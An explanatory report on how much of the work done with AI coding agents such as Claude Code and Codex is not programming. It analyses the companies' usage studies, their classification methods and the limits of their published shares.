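# Non-programming work delegated to AI coding agents

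## What counts as non-programming work, and why can a coding agent do it?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and changes files and runs commands on a computer until it has done what a user asked. The two best documented are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code came first, in about February 2025, based on *Claude Cowork* (Fabisevich, 2026), which counted eleven months of access for developers as of 12 January 2026. OpenAI followed on 16 April 2025 with Codex CLI. *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent* (Kahn, 2025) described it as an open-source agent to help programmers code. CLI stands for command-line interface, which means the user types commands in a terminal window.

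Both companies designed their tools for programmers. On release day, Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, copied out part of the instructions built into Codex CLI, which describe a coding assistant that works on a "local codebase". People soon gave these tools other jobs too. Work counts as non-programming if the requested result is something other than software, even if the agent writes code to produce it.

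### The loop and the shell

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, handles the coding agent's other functions. Anthropic, for example, calls its harness Claude Code and the model inside it Claude.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's harness puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to do something on the computer, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends it all back, so the model can use the list of files when it produces the next command. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. One instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls,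 but MIT's *Agentic Coding* says that 200 lines of code are enough for the core of a harness.

The most important tool is the shell, a text interface for typing commands to a computer. Programmers use it to run tests and save versions of their code, but it can start any program on the machine that accepts commands, including ones that convert PDFs, rename photographs or download web pages. Claude can therefore do anything the user can do from the command line, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

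That breadth comes from the original purpose. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (29 September 2025) says the company wanted Claude to write code as programmers do, so it gave Claude the tools programmers have: a terminal and the means to find, create and edit files. The same tools let it read tables of data, search the web and draw charts, without a separate mode for office work.

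An agent that can run any command can also delete any file, so both products limit its use of the shell. Codex confines its shell commands to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and tells the model which folders it may write to, whether it has network access and when to ask the user first. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so external tools that a user connects need their own guardrails. In Claude Code, the user picks a permission mode. In one mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. In another, it only reads and proposes a plan. In a third, an automatic check handles most approvals and blocks risky actions.

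Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic warns that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases. That gap matters a good deal for non-programming work, because restoring a file can't undo an action such as cancelling a subscription, whereas a bad edit to a program can be fixed before the program ships. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of slides from UT Austin, advises limiting the agent to the programs, files and network access the task needs, and using approvals for exceptions.

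### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a user has a folder of 200 PDF invoices and a file of bank payments. The user asks the agent for a reconciled spreadsheet that lists every invoice with the payment that settled it. The work might go like this, with made-up numbers.

1. The agent lists the folder and finds 200 PDFs and `payments.csv`, a plain-text table from the bank.
2. It converts a handful of the PDFs to text and reads them, to see where suppliers put the invoice number, the date and the total.
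3. It writes a short script in Python, a common programming language, to pull those items out of all 200 files.
4. It runs the script. The output has 187 rows and 13 errors. Nine of the failed files are scans, which are pictures with no text in them, and four come from a supplier that prints the total on the second page.
5. It runs a text-recognition program on the nine scans, adapts the script for the other four files and tries again. This time there are 200 rows, but two carry the same invoice number because someone saved one invoice twice. That leaves 199 invoices.
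6. It compares the 199 with the bank's table. For 194 of them the number and amount agree, three have no payment, and two have a payment of the wrong size.
7. It writes the spreadsheet, puts the five open cases and the duplicate on a separate sheet, checks the totals and reports back.

The user still has to judge whether a payment that is £40 short is an agreed discount or a mistake, because the folder doesn't contain that information. The script has no further use, and the user can delete it without ever having opened it.

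The model can read invoices directly, but one reason to write a script is that the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window, and every command's output counts towards it. When the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can lose early instructions such as "leave out the credit notes". A script can process 200 files without passing their contents through the model. It also applies the same rule to every file, so its mistakes tend to come in groups that a person can spot, like the four invoices with the total on the other side of the page.

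The steps in this example are common. In the same post on the Agent SDK, Anthropic describes an email agent that writes code to download a PDF attachment, convert it to text and search it. The post also says that Claude creates Excel, Word and PowerPoint files in Anthropic's chat product by writing a Python script. Ars Technica's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026) lists making an expense report from a folder of receipt photos, a task similar to the invoice job, among Anthropic's examples.

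*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes a real example. Willison, a software developer, was trying out Cowork, which he judged to be Claude Code with a less intimidating interface. He asked it which of his recent blog drafts he had not yet published and which were closest to ready. The agent first ran a shell command to list the 46 drafts changed in the previous 90 days, then searched his site 44 times and named three candidates. He was pleased with the answer, although one of the three was already in a software manual and had never been meant for the blog.

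### Three questions that people confuse

Is the invoice job programming? That depends on which of three questions one has in mind.

- Is the result software? No, it is a spreadsheet.
- Is the user a programmer? The request does not settle it. A bookkeeper could have typed it, and so could a software engineer doing her own accounts.
- Did the agent write code on the way? Yes, a script that it ran, repaired and ran again.

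A job can also produce software for a user who is not a programmer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of Claude Code sessions, gives the example of a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts.

| Task | Result is software? | User is a programmer? | Agent writes code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 invoices into a reconciled spreadsheet | No | Could be either | Yes |
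| Lawyer's script for missing clauses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Willison's list of unpublished drafts | No | Yes | Shell commands, at least |
| Developer's bug fix | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mixing up the questions distorts any count of non-programming work, by including some programming and leaving out some work that belongs. Counting by user classifies the lawyer's script as non-programming work and the engineer's accounts as programming. Counting by whether the agent wrote code leaves out the invoices and most other work on large sets of files, because agents write scripts to process that many files.

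OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies both classify work by its aim. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of Codex, sorts each request by the outcome the user asked for, regardless of the tools the agent used. Anthropic sorts sessions by their goal and infers the user's occupation separately, with an explicit rule that coding is not evidence of a coding job.

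The wording of a request can still change whether it counts as programming. If the user with the invoices asks for "a tool I can run every month", the agent may write almost the same script, but the job is now programming because the script is what the user wanted.

### How the use came to light

Anthropic noticed people using Claude Code for non-programming work before it measured that use. *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes the company's surprise in 2025 at how many non-technical users tried Claude Code. People who had never opened a terminal were using it to build agents that organised folders, removed duplicate files and wrote spreadsheet formulas.

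The launch post for the office product, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), gives a slightly different account. It says developers used Claude Code for coding, as the company expected, and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else". Both accounts can be true, since the other describes who the new users were, while this one describes programmers using the tool to produce results other than code.

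VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* quotes a list of non-programming tasks for coding agents from Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic. It includes researching holidays, making slide decks, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive, and controlling an oven.

By September 2025, Anthropic had renamed the Claude Code SDK the Claude Agent SDK. The software development kit let outside developers build their own agents on the same harness as Claude Code. Anthropic explained that the harness could run many other kinds of agent, and that its own staff already used Claude Code for deep research, video creation and note-taking, among other things. In its *Migration guide*, Anthropic likewise describes the kit as good for agents "beyond coding tasks".

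These first-hand statements show that such use existed in 2025, but they contain no numbers and come from a company that sells products to people who do not program. Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, had reached a similar view. He called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool and said it could help with almost anything on a computer, "provided you know what you're doing with it", a condition the marketing leaves out.

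### How researchers count it

Measuring the share of non-programming work requires sorting a very large number of private sessions without people reading them. Both companies use a classifier, a language model instructed to read a session or a request and assign it a label from a fixed list. The researchers see only totals. Anthropic adds that no researcher reads individual transcripts and that its totals appear only above a minimum number of distinct users.

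Anthropic gives one label to each session, a continuous exchange between a user and the agent, while OpenAI labels each request, a single instruction. Suppose the user, once the invoice spreadsheet is done, asks in the same session for a small web page where colleagues can upload next month's invoices. OpenAI would label the two requests separately. Anthropic would give the whole session one label, so its statistics would leave out either the spreadsheet or the web page.

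Anthropic checked its session labels against telemetry, the technical record that Claude Code keeps of every session, which includes whether any lines of code changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show such changes. This supports the programming labels but helps much less with the others. The invoice session would also show new lines of code because of its throwaway script, and telemetry doesn't show whether a script is the end product or only a means to it. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, which could still leave many disagreements. It says that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the standard.

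Labels can also shift while behaviour stays the same. In the data for its Cowork study, Anthropic saw a shift in category shares around 11 May 2026 that a change in its labelling system explained better than a change in what people did, and it used only the data from after the shift. Any reported trend in these shares could also reflect a labelling change unless someone has ruled that out.

Anthropic lists nine "work modes" for Claude Code. Four cover code directly: building, fixing, testing, and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. A fifth is operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, running pipelines and monitoring systems. Two involve working out what to do, by studying an existing system or planning a change. The last two are analysing data and communicating through presentations and other prose. Anthropic describes these two as work that is unrelated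 to code or where code is incidental to the final product. The invoices belong under data analysis.

This list gives two ways to count non-programming work. The strict count covers only use that results in data analysis or prose, while the broad count also includes operating software. In Anthropic's sample, the strict count is 13% of sessions and the broad count is 30%.

Setting up a server or finding out why a nightly backup failed can reasonably be counted as non-programming work, because the user wants a working system, which may not require a new program. Systems administrators have also long done such work as a separate occupation. But much of the deploying and configuring that coding agents do probably serves software the same user is writing, and a developer who puts her own application online would not think she had stopped programming. The strict count, which excludes this work,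 is therefore the safer minimum, though it probably misses some non-programming tasks. For example, an agent that sorts a user's mail every morning could be classified under orchestration, which is one of the code modes, and it is unclear where the oven example belongs.

OpenAI's list fits the strict count reasonably well. It has separate headings for data analysis, for documents and spreadsheets, and for business processes, and invoices and reconciliation appear by name under finance and accounting. The list fits the broad count badly because its heading for engineering operations includes both programming and non-programming work. Configuring servers and monitoring live systems belong in the broad count, but managing code repositories and the pipelines that turn code into shipped software is part of a programmer's daily routine. A broad count for Codex that includes the whole heading will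 be too high.

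## How much of the work in Claude Code is not programming?

From October 2025 to April 2026, the strict count, which covers data analysis and prose, averaged 13%. The broad count, which also includes operating software, averaged 30%. Both shares rose fast over the period, reaching about 20% and 41% by April.

All four numbers come from one Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. That is about 1.7 sessions per person over seven months. Claude Code users run the agent for an average of 20 hours a week, so the sample includes only a small fraction of what most of them did with it. The study can therefore be used to estimate the share of sessions spent on each kind of work, but not the share of people who do it. A figure of 13% could mean that one user in eight does nothing but analysis and prose, or that nearly everyone does a little.

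If Anthropic drew the sessions at random, the sampling error on a 13% share would be only about a tenth of a percentage point in a sample this large. The serious doubts are about which sessions went into the sample and whether the model labelled them correctly.

### Three ways to add up the modes

Anthropic's text gives building, fixing and operating their own figures and combines the other six work modes in pairs.

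| Work mode | Share of sessions | Counts as non-programming? |
|---|---|---|
| Building something new | 25% | No |
| Fixing something broken | 26% | No |
| Testing code; orchestrating agents or pipelines | 5% together | No |
| Operating software | 17% | Broad count only |
| Understanding a system; planning a change | 14% together | No, but some readers include it |
| Analysing data; communicating in prose or slides | 13% together | Strict and broad counts |

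The modes that deal directly with code add up to 56%. In a sample of 400,000 sessions, the strict count is about 52,000 and the broad count is about 120,000.

Subtracting the 56% from 100% leaves 44% of sessions, but these include planning changes to software and studying how it works, which programmers did long before they had agents. A plan for a program or an explanation of one is not itself software. But Anthropic describes planning as working out a change before making it, and most people who study how a software system works do so because they want to change it. *Seven Months In* (2026), a commentary on the study, counts the whole 44% as non-programming and says that over 40% of sessions "no longer have writing code as their core purpose".

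The 44% figure also depends on how people divide their work into sessions. If a developer asks for a plan in one session and opens another to carry it out, the first counts toward the 44% and the second toward the 56%. If she does the same work in a single session, the classifier will probably label it as building, and the whole session will count toward the 56%.

Some of the planning and understanding sessions surely belong in a count of non-programming work. For example, a finance manager might ask how the company's billing system calculates refunds because a customer has complained, without intending to change the code. The 14% figure doesn't distinguish her session from a developer's, so leaving out the whole group is safer, even though the count then misses a few people like her.

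### What took the place of bug fixes

The mix of work changed a good deal over the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%. ("Writing" here means documents. In its overall breakdown, Anthropic also uses the word for writing new code, which is easy to misread.)

Shares add up to 100%, so when one falls the others rise even if nobody does more of them. If users needed fewer repairs and did everything else as before, operating software and analysis would each make up a larger share of the work. *Seven Months In* describes the change in roughly this way, as a share that fixing "freed up" and that went to operations and writing.

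Sessions that were not about fixing rose from 67% to 81% of the total, a factor of 1.21. If the other modes had kept the same proportions relative to one another, each one's share of the total would have grown by that factor.

| Kind of session | October 2025 | April 2026 if the rest grew in proportion | April 2026 as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing | 33% | 19% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 17% | 21% |
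| Analysis and prose | about 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Everything else | about 43% | 52% | about 40% |

The fall in fixing accounts for about three of the seven percentage points that operating software gained, and for only two of the ten that analysis and prose gained. Rounding can't explain the rest of the gain in analysis and prose, because even if they had started at 12%, proportional growth would have taken them only to 14.5%, well short of 20%.

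The rest of the gain came from the modes in the last row (building, testing, orchestrating, understanding and planning). The drop in repairs by itself would have raised their combined share to 52%, but it fell to about 40%. So Claude Code use shifted towards non-programming work by more than the drop in repairs would explain.

*Seven Months In* also suggests that debugging became a step inside larger sessions rather than disappearing. This is plausible because each session gets only one label. If a user asks for a new feature, has the agent fix what breaks and then puts the result online, the session counts only as building or operating. This shift could explain part of the rise in operating software. It fits building less well because the group that contains building shrank, although building may have grown within that group while planning fell. It hardly explains the rise in analysis and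 prose, because few people repair a program while writing a report. That rise more likely happened because existing users handed over more such work and new users arrived with it. Anthropic found that management, sales and legal were the fastest-growing occupations outside software.

A change in the labelling could also produce a trend, as one did in Anthropic's Cowork data in May 2026. This is less of a concern here because the sessions end in April and Anthropic used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for all its classifiers unless it noted otherwise.

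The share of analysis and prose in Claude Code doubled even though two developments in the same months should have held the non-programming share down. Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, which gave people another tool for office work. Coding work was also moving into Claude Code from the chat site, Claude.ai. In the March 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of conversations to 19% between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because coding was moving to the channel through which Claude Code reaches the model.

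The study reports shares of sessions, so it doesn't show that people used Claude Code less for programming. The share spent on fixing fell from 33% in October to 19% in April, but if the total number of sessions rose by more than 74%, people still ran more fixing sessions in April than in October. Growth on that scale is fairly likely. Anthropic cites research in which the share of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025 on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

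Sessions also differ in value. Anthropic estimated what each one would cost on a freelance marketplace by matching it to real job postings, and found that the average rose by 27% over the period. Building sessions gained about 43%, operating 34% and fixing 32%. Because the overall average rose by less than all three of these large groups, something else must have pulled it down. Other kinds of sessions may have gained less, or the mix may have shifted towards cheaper jobs, possibly through a growing share of short documents. Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them only for comparisons, so this is only a hint that 20% of sessions may account for less than 20% of the value.

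### Which sessions are missing

The study covers Claude Code in the terminal, on Claude.ai and in the desktop app. Anthropic left out three other ways of using it:

- Code editors made by other companies, where Claude Code runs inside the program in which a developer already writes code.
- Agents that outside developers built with Anthropic's software development kit.
- "Headless" mode, in which someone starts Claude Code with a single prompt and no conversation follows. A script can do this too, for example every night at two o'clock.

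Anthropic gives two reasons. First, much of this use is automated, with Claude Code built into another tool and no person taking part. Second, even when a person is present, the company doesn't see the whole session. It acknowledges that the non-interactive part is "a substantial share of activity" but gives no figure.

Including the missing sessions could raise or lower the share. People who work in a code editor are mostly writing code, so including them would probably lower it. Agents built with the kit could move it either way, since they might review code or answer customers' emails. As an illustration, if there were as many excluded sessions as included ones and 5% of the excluded sessions were analysis or prose, the strict count for all Claude Code use would be 9%. If 30% of them were, it would be 21.5%. The 13% therefore describes people who talk to Claude Code directly and shouldn't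 be applied to everything the agent does.

When work is counted by session, a session with one prompt counts the same as one that lasts all afternoon, so the share of sessions can differ from the share of the agent's working time. Prose sessions may be short. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt, while a typical session in the Claude Code study has about four turns. The two samples may not match, but if prose sessions are shorter, they make up a smaller share of the agent's working time than of its sessions.

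Because each session gets only one label, the share of sessions with at least some non-programming work is probably higher than the 13% labeled as analysis or prose. Suppose one in ten coding sessions also includes some analysis or prose, and one in ten analysis or prose sessions also includes some programming. Then 5.6% of all sessions would contain non-programming work that the labels don't record, while only 1.3% would contain unrecorded programming, because coding sessions are much more common.

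### Checking the labels

Anthropic checked its classifier's labels against telemetry and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. Building and fixing make up 51% of the sample, so sessions with this label but no code changes are at most about 5% of all sessions. Some of them were probably unsuccessful attempts at programming. If all of them were really analysis or prose, the strict count would rise from 13% to about 18%.

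The true figure could be even higher than 18%, because a session like the invoice job would pass the check if the classifier mislabeled it as building a tool.

The opposite mistake is even harder to catch this way. A developer might ask for a script that her team will run every week to summarise sales, and the classifier might label the request as data analysis because of the summary. New code appears in the record whether the user keeps the script or just the table it produces, so someone testing the non-code labels would have to find out which one the user kept.

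Such mistakes matter more for a small category than for a large one. Suppose the classifier finds 90% of the true analysis and prose sessions but also puts 5% of all other sessions in that category. A measured share of 13% would then mean a true share of 9.4%, because the 5% applies to a much larger number of sessions. If the classifier instead mislabels only 1% of other sessions but misses 30% of the real ones, the true share would be 17.4%. These error rates are invented, but they are not unreasonably high, given that Anthropic claims agreement with a stronger model only on "the majority of sessions".

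The published shares of the nine modes add up to exactly 100%, so there is also no label for sessions that fit none of them. Another of Anthropic's classifiers found no clear goal in about 7.7% of the sample, or some 31,000 sessions. Those sessions must have been counted under the nine modes, and if many of them were assigned to a small mode, they could distort its share.

Anthropic's appendix contains the full instructions for the classifiers, so outsiders can judge the wording but can't repeat the analysis on private sessions. They could try the same instructions on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from which Anthropic took many of its examples, and have people check the results. That would test how well the classifier recognises a spreadsheet job, but not whether the 13% figure is accurate, because people who publish their sessions may use the agent differently from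 those who don't.

### Why the Economic Index had no answer

Anthropic had reported on Claude Code before, but its methods could not show how much of the use was non-programming.

Anthropic (2025) studied 500,000 interactions with Claude.ai and Claude Code from 6 to 13 April 2025, about two months after Claude Code's release, to see how AI was changing software development. It filtered the Claude.ai conversations to keep only those about coding. It describes no such filter for Claude Code, so that part of the sample may well have included a few reports and spreadsheets, but the analysis treated all of it as coding. When it compared software work with other work, it looked only at Claude.ai, "because Claude Code specializes in software applications". Because of that assumption, the study can't show how much of the work in Claude Code was not programming.

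The results contain weak evidence of other work. Python made up 14% of queries across the two products, and SQL, a language for retrieving and managing data in databases, made up another 6%. Anthropic thought that these probably included many data science and analytics tasks. But people also write ordinary software in Python, so you can't tell from the language alone whether a user wanted a program or a chart.

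Later editions of the Index had a different problem. They sampled traffic from Anthropic's API, which other programs use to send text to Claude and get replies. By March 2026, Claude Code accounted for a large share of that traffic. Anthropic says Claude Code splits its work into smaller API calls, which the Index labels as separate tasks.

Suppose reconciling the 200 invoices takes 20 calls, 12 of which deal with writing, running and repairing the script. A sample of calls would show 12 programming tasks and eight others, although the user asked for one spreadsheet and no software. Long jobs also count for more. A bug that takes 100 calls to find has 100 times the weight of a letter that the agent drafts in one. Adding up the labels would give a share of calls, which can't easily be converted into a share of jobs.

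The Index's categories also made it hard to separate programming from other work. The Index matches each conversation to a task from O*NET, a US government list of what people in different occupations do, and then groups the tasks by occupation. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of Claude.ai conversations in the March 2026 edition. That group includes data scientists and statisticians, so a request for a sales forecast can be counted in it along with a request for a mobile app. An earlier edition has the same limitation. In it, Anthropic found use concentrated in certain tasks, "most of them related to coding".

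The June 2026 edition came closer to measuring this. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use AI, and introduced a classifier that labels each conversation's main output as one of more than 30 types. The classifier is close to what is needed to separate spreadsheets from software, but the main breakdown of outputs covers chat and Cowork, and includes Claude Code mostly for comparison.

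That edition also reports that Claude Code requests about backend architecture, debugging and data storage fell the most at weekends, while those about AI agent design, trading algorithms and games rose the most. People's own projects in Claude Code seem to include plenty of programming, so personal use should not be used as a proxy for non-programming use.

### After June 2026

The April 2026 shares appear to be the latest for Claude Code users in general. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index page still listed 26 June as its last update. The company has since published figures on two narrower groups.

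*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that the company's employees worked. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Contracts processed and sales closed per person rose, as did code output. This points to heavy use outside programming at one unusual company, but the six-to-one figure measures hours rather than sessions, and the main findings don't divide the agents' time by kind of work.

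The other group is people who use Claude for research. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic released a study of 207,049 of their sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Data analysis was the purpose of 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions. The Claude Code share is far above the 13% for analysis and prose together among users at large.

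The study selected for research use, and researchers have a lot of data to analyse, so that figure is not evidence of a jump since April. It does suggest that the share depends heavily on who is using the tool. If researchers went from 5% to 10% of all Claude Code sessions and no user changed habits, their data analysis alone would add about 2.4 points to the strict count, before subtracting any analysis and prose in the sessions they displaced.

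## How much of the work in Codex is not programming?

Programming and related tasks are the most common work in Codex for every group of users that OpenAI has studied, and OpenAI's own staff use it for the widest range of other work. Both findings come from Johnston and colleagues, who labelled a month of requests by the outcome each user wanted. They report the categories separately and give no total for non-programming work, so a figure comparable to the 13% strict count for Claude Code would depend on which categories are included.

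### Whose requests the study counted

The study compares people with individual accounts (OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans), people with organisational accounts (Business and Enterprise plans) and OpenAI's own workers. The task shares cover the 28 days to 11 June 2026. For the two outside groups, the researchers sampled 4% of users and left out anyone who had not used Codex in that time.

Among people active on either ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of organisational users and nearly everyone at OpenAI. The individual results therefore cover a small group of early adopters, while the OpenAI results cover almost the whole workforce, including lawyers and recruiters.

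A request can be very small. In the week before 11 June, Codex used an external tool in 60.3% of turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response) and only wrote a reply in the rest. Requests also tend to shrink as an exchange goes on. Among individual users, the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take an experienced person over an hour, as estimated by another classifier. If the user with the 200 invoices follows up with "make the duplicates red" and "now sort by date", each of these counts as much as the original job. Work that needs many small corrections therefore makes up a larger share of requests than of the agent's effort.

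Johnston and colleagues tested their classifiers for personas and task length, and listed real job titles to support a third classifier, but they report no test of the task labels. The error bars on their task charts cover only random variation in which users were sampled. They also dropped requests labelled "other" and don't give the number in the text. If many of those requests were for tasks outside software, the shares for software are somewhat too high.

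All six authors worked on the study as OpenAI staff or paid contractors. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that every number comes from the company that sells Codex.

### Forty-three kinds of request

The list of labels has ten top categories and 43 narrower labels within them. Sorting the categories by the kind of result gives this:

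| Top category | Labels within it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Code implementation | Backend features, frontend interfaces, app prototypes, games, refactoring, bug fixing | Programming |
| Code understanding | Questions about code, planning | Programming |
| Code validation | Security audits, testing | Programming |
| Engineering operations | Repository management, build and release pipelines, environment configuration, job management, production monitoring | First two labels programming, other three broad count |
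| Application management | Configuring Codex, data entry, browser actions | Last two labels strict count, first unclear |
| Data analysis | Queries, interpretation, processing, labelling | Strict count |
| Research | Internal knowledge, markets and competitors, financial markets, web search | Strict count |
| Knowledge artifacts | Documents, presentations, spreadsheets, multimedia, PDFs | Strict count |
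| Collaboration | Drafting messages, summarising messages, scheduling, task management, meeting support | Strict count |
| Business function workflows | Finance, sales, marketing, product and design, customer support, recruiting, legal | Strict count |

"Research" in this list means looking things up on the web or in a company's own files, so a scientist's experiment would mostly fall under other headings.

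Several labels in the strict count also include paperwork for software projects. The label for documents covers memos and reports, but also READMEs (files that introduce a software project), runbooks (instructions for keeping a system running) and specifications. A developer who asks for a README gets the same label as someone who asks for a letter to a landlord. This follows from the rule about outcomes, since the result is prose, but Johnston and colleagues count documentation as part of producing software. The label for product and design covers requirements and user stories, which describe what a program should do for its users. Task management includes tickets, which for a software team are mostly about software.

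Some non-programming work is also classified as programming. An analyst who asks for a sales dashboard may only want to see the sales, but a dashboard built as a working app counts as code implementation. So does the code that moves data into a company's database every night.

Application management is the oddest of the ten categories, because Johnston and colleagues list it with the software categories even though two of its three labels cover ordinary office chores: typing records into forms or customer databases, and clicking through websites for the user. The third label covers setting up Codex, such as writing its standing instructions, connecting it to other apps or scheduling automatic runs. This label applies whether a developer is setting up Codex for a codebase or a lawyer is setting it up for her calendar.

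Setting up Codex may account for much of application management. In their appendix, Johnston and colleagues name "code configuration" among the common narrower activities, but the list of labels has no such entry. They probably mean Codex configuration, which is hard to count as either programming or office work.

For some jobs, the choice of label does not affect the total. The invoice job could be labeled as finance and accounting, a spreadsheet or data processing, and the strict count includes all three labels. But the classifier's choice does affect how the categories rank, so small differences between data analysis, knowledge artifacts and business workflows deserve little weight.

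### What people asked for

Johnston and colleagues plot each category's share as a bar and compare the bars in words, so their text supports claims about the order of the categories and the direction of differences rather than exact shares. In all three populations, the most common categories were tied to producing software. Engineering operations, code implementation, code understanding, application management and code validation together made up a large share of each population's work.

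The common narrower labels were questions about code, environment configuration, documents, repository management, bug fixing and "code configuration". Of these, only documents belong in the strict count, and some of those are READMEs.

The broad count for Codex depends mostly on how to divide the engineering operations category, which mixes programming with running systems. It is the largest category in most of the study's breakdowns by job and seniority, so treating all of it as programming, or all of it as non-programming, could change the count a lot.

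Organisational users concentrated more on writing and understanding code. OpenAI's staff did more research, business workflows and engineering operations. The text adds little about individual accounts beyond the general finding that software work is the most common use.

The range is wider at OpenAI partly because the average there includes people whose jobs never involved code, while outside companies' Codex users are still mostly developers. This can't be the whole explanation, because documents, collaboration and application management were common uses in both developer and other roles inside OpenAI.

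OpenAI also makes such use unusually easy. Its staff have no limits on how much they use the models, and the company ran training sessions on Codex. In the week to 11 June, 96.2% of Codex users at OpenAI used at least one "skill", a stored set of instructions and tools for a recurring task, compared with 30.4% of organisational users and 25.7% of individuals. At OpenAI, 50.9% of conversations about collaboration used a skill. An agent can't summarise a team's messages or move a meeting until someone has connected it to the messages and the calendar. Many outside companies probably haven't made those connections yet, which may partly explain why they use Codex for a smaller range of tasks.

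Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI as an example of what use may look like when there are few barriers to it, though they acknowledge that it isn't a typical organisation. The evidence fits that reading, but a comparison of three populations in one month can't separate the effects of easier access from those of working at an AI company.

### Three measures of a share

OpenAI's figures for Codex use several measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose four people use it for a month, with these made-up numbers:

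| User | Requests | Of which non-programming | User's own share | Output tokens | Of which non-programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 200 | 10 | 5% | 900,000 | 20,000 |
| Ben | 40 | 6 | 15% | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Carla | 10 | 8 | 80% | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Dan | 5 | 0 | 0% | 5,000 | 0 |

Output tokens are the units of text that the model generates, including the commands and scripts it writes along the way.

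- **The average user's mix** is 25%, the average of 5%, 15%, 80% and 0%. Carla counts as much as Ana, although Ana sent 20 times as many requests.
- **Reach**, the share of users who did any non-programming work, is 75%. One request is enough to count.
- **The share of output tokens** is 4%, because Ana's programming produces most of the text.

All three measures are valid. The average user's mix best describes what a typical user does, reach shows how many people have tried something, and tokens come closest to measuring how much the model did. But the token share probably understates office work, since a long debugging session can generate far more text than a finished two-page memo contains.

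The average engineer with an organisational account generated 26.8% of their tokens in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT. But Codex accounted for 88.3% of all these engineers' tokens, because heavy Codex users produced most of the total.

Two shorter publications from June 2026 add figures of their own. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), published on 2 June, covers mainly the users whom the company classes as knowledge workers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), published on 25 June, is a web summary of the study. The published task figures divide up as follows:

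| Figure | Source | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of individual, organisational and OpenAI users | Johnston and colleagues | Average user's mix of requests |
| Users who made each kind of request at least once | Johnston and colleagues | Reach over 28 days |
| Tasks by job title, seniority and manager status | Johnston and colleagues | Output tokens |
| Tasks of individual users by persona | Johnston and colleagues | Average user's mix of output tokens |
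| Tasks by department at OpenAI | OpenAI, 25 June | Output tokens |
| Tasks of knowledge workers | OpenAI, 2 June | Reach over a week |

The web summary gives one of the few percentages for a share of work. It reports that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what workers in OpenAI's business functions did with Codex, which the accompanying chart measures in output tokens. Up to three quarters of their use was therefore for other work. If code generates more text than office work, that share might be even larger when counted by request.

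The summary also reports that knowledge work was the largest category in finance, marketing, operations and some other departments. This seems to contradict the study, in which engineering operations dominated across job titles, probably because the web chart uses broader categories. If a department used 30% of its tokens for engineering operations and 20% each for documents, research and messages, engineering operations would be the largest of the study's ten categories. But if the chart grouped the other three as knowledge work, that category would be larger, at 60%.

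### What knowledge workers do in a week

According to OpenAI's report of 2 June, 72% of knowledge workers produced knowledge artifacts each week, which include documents, images, video, PDFs and spreadsheets. 47% did engineering operations, 46% implemented code and 41% did research. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* adds that 42% did application management.

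These five percentages overlap and add up to 248%, so the average knowledge worker used at least two or three of the categories in a week. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the boundary between software work and other knowledge work has blurred. That is a fair reading, but the 46% doesn't show what share of requests involve code. It includes a marketer who asks for one small script among 50 requests in a week, so code could make up a tenth of knowledge workers' requests, or a third.

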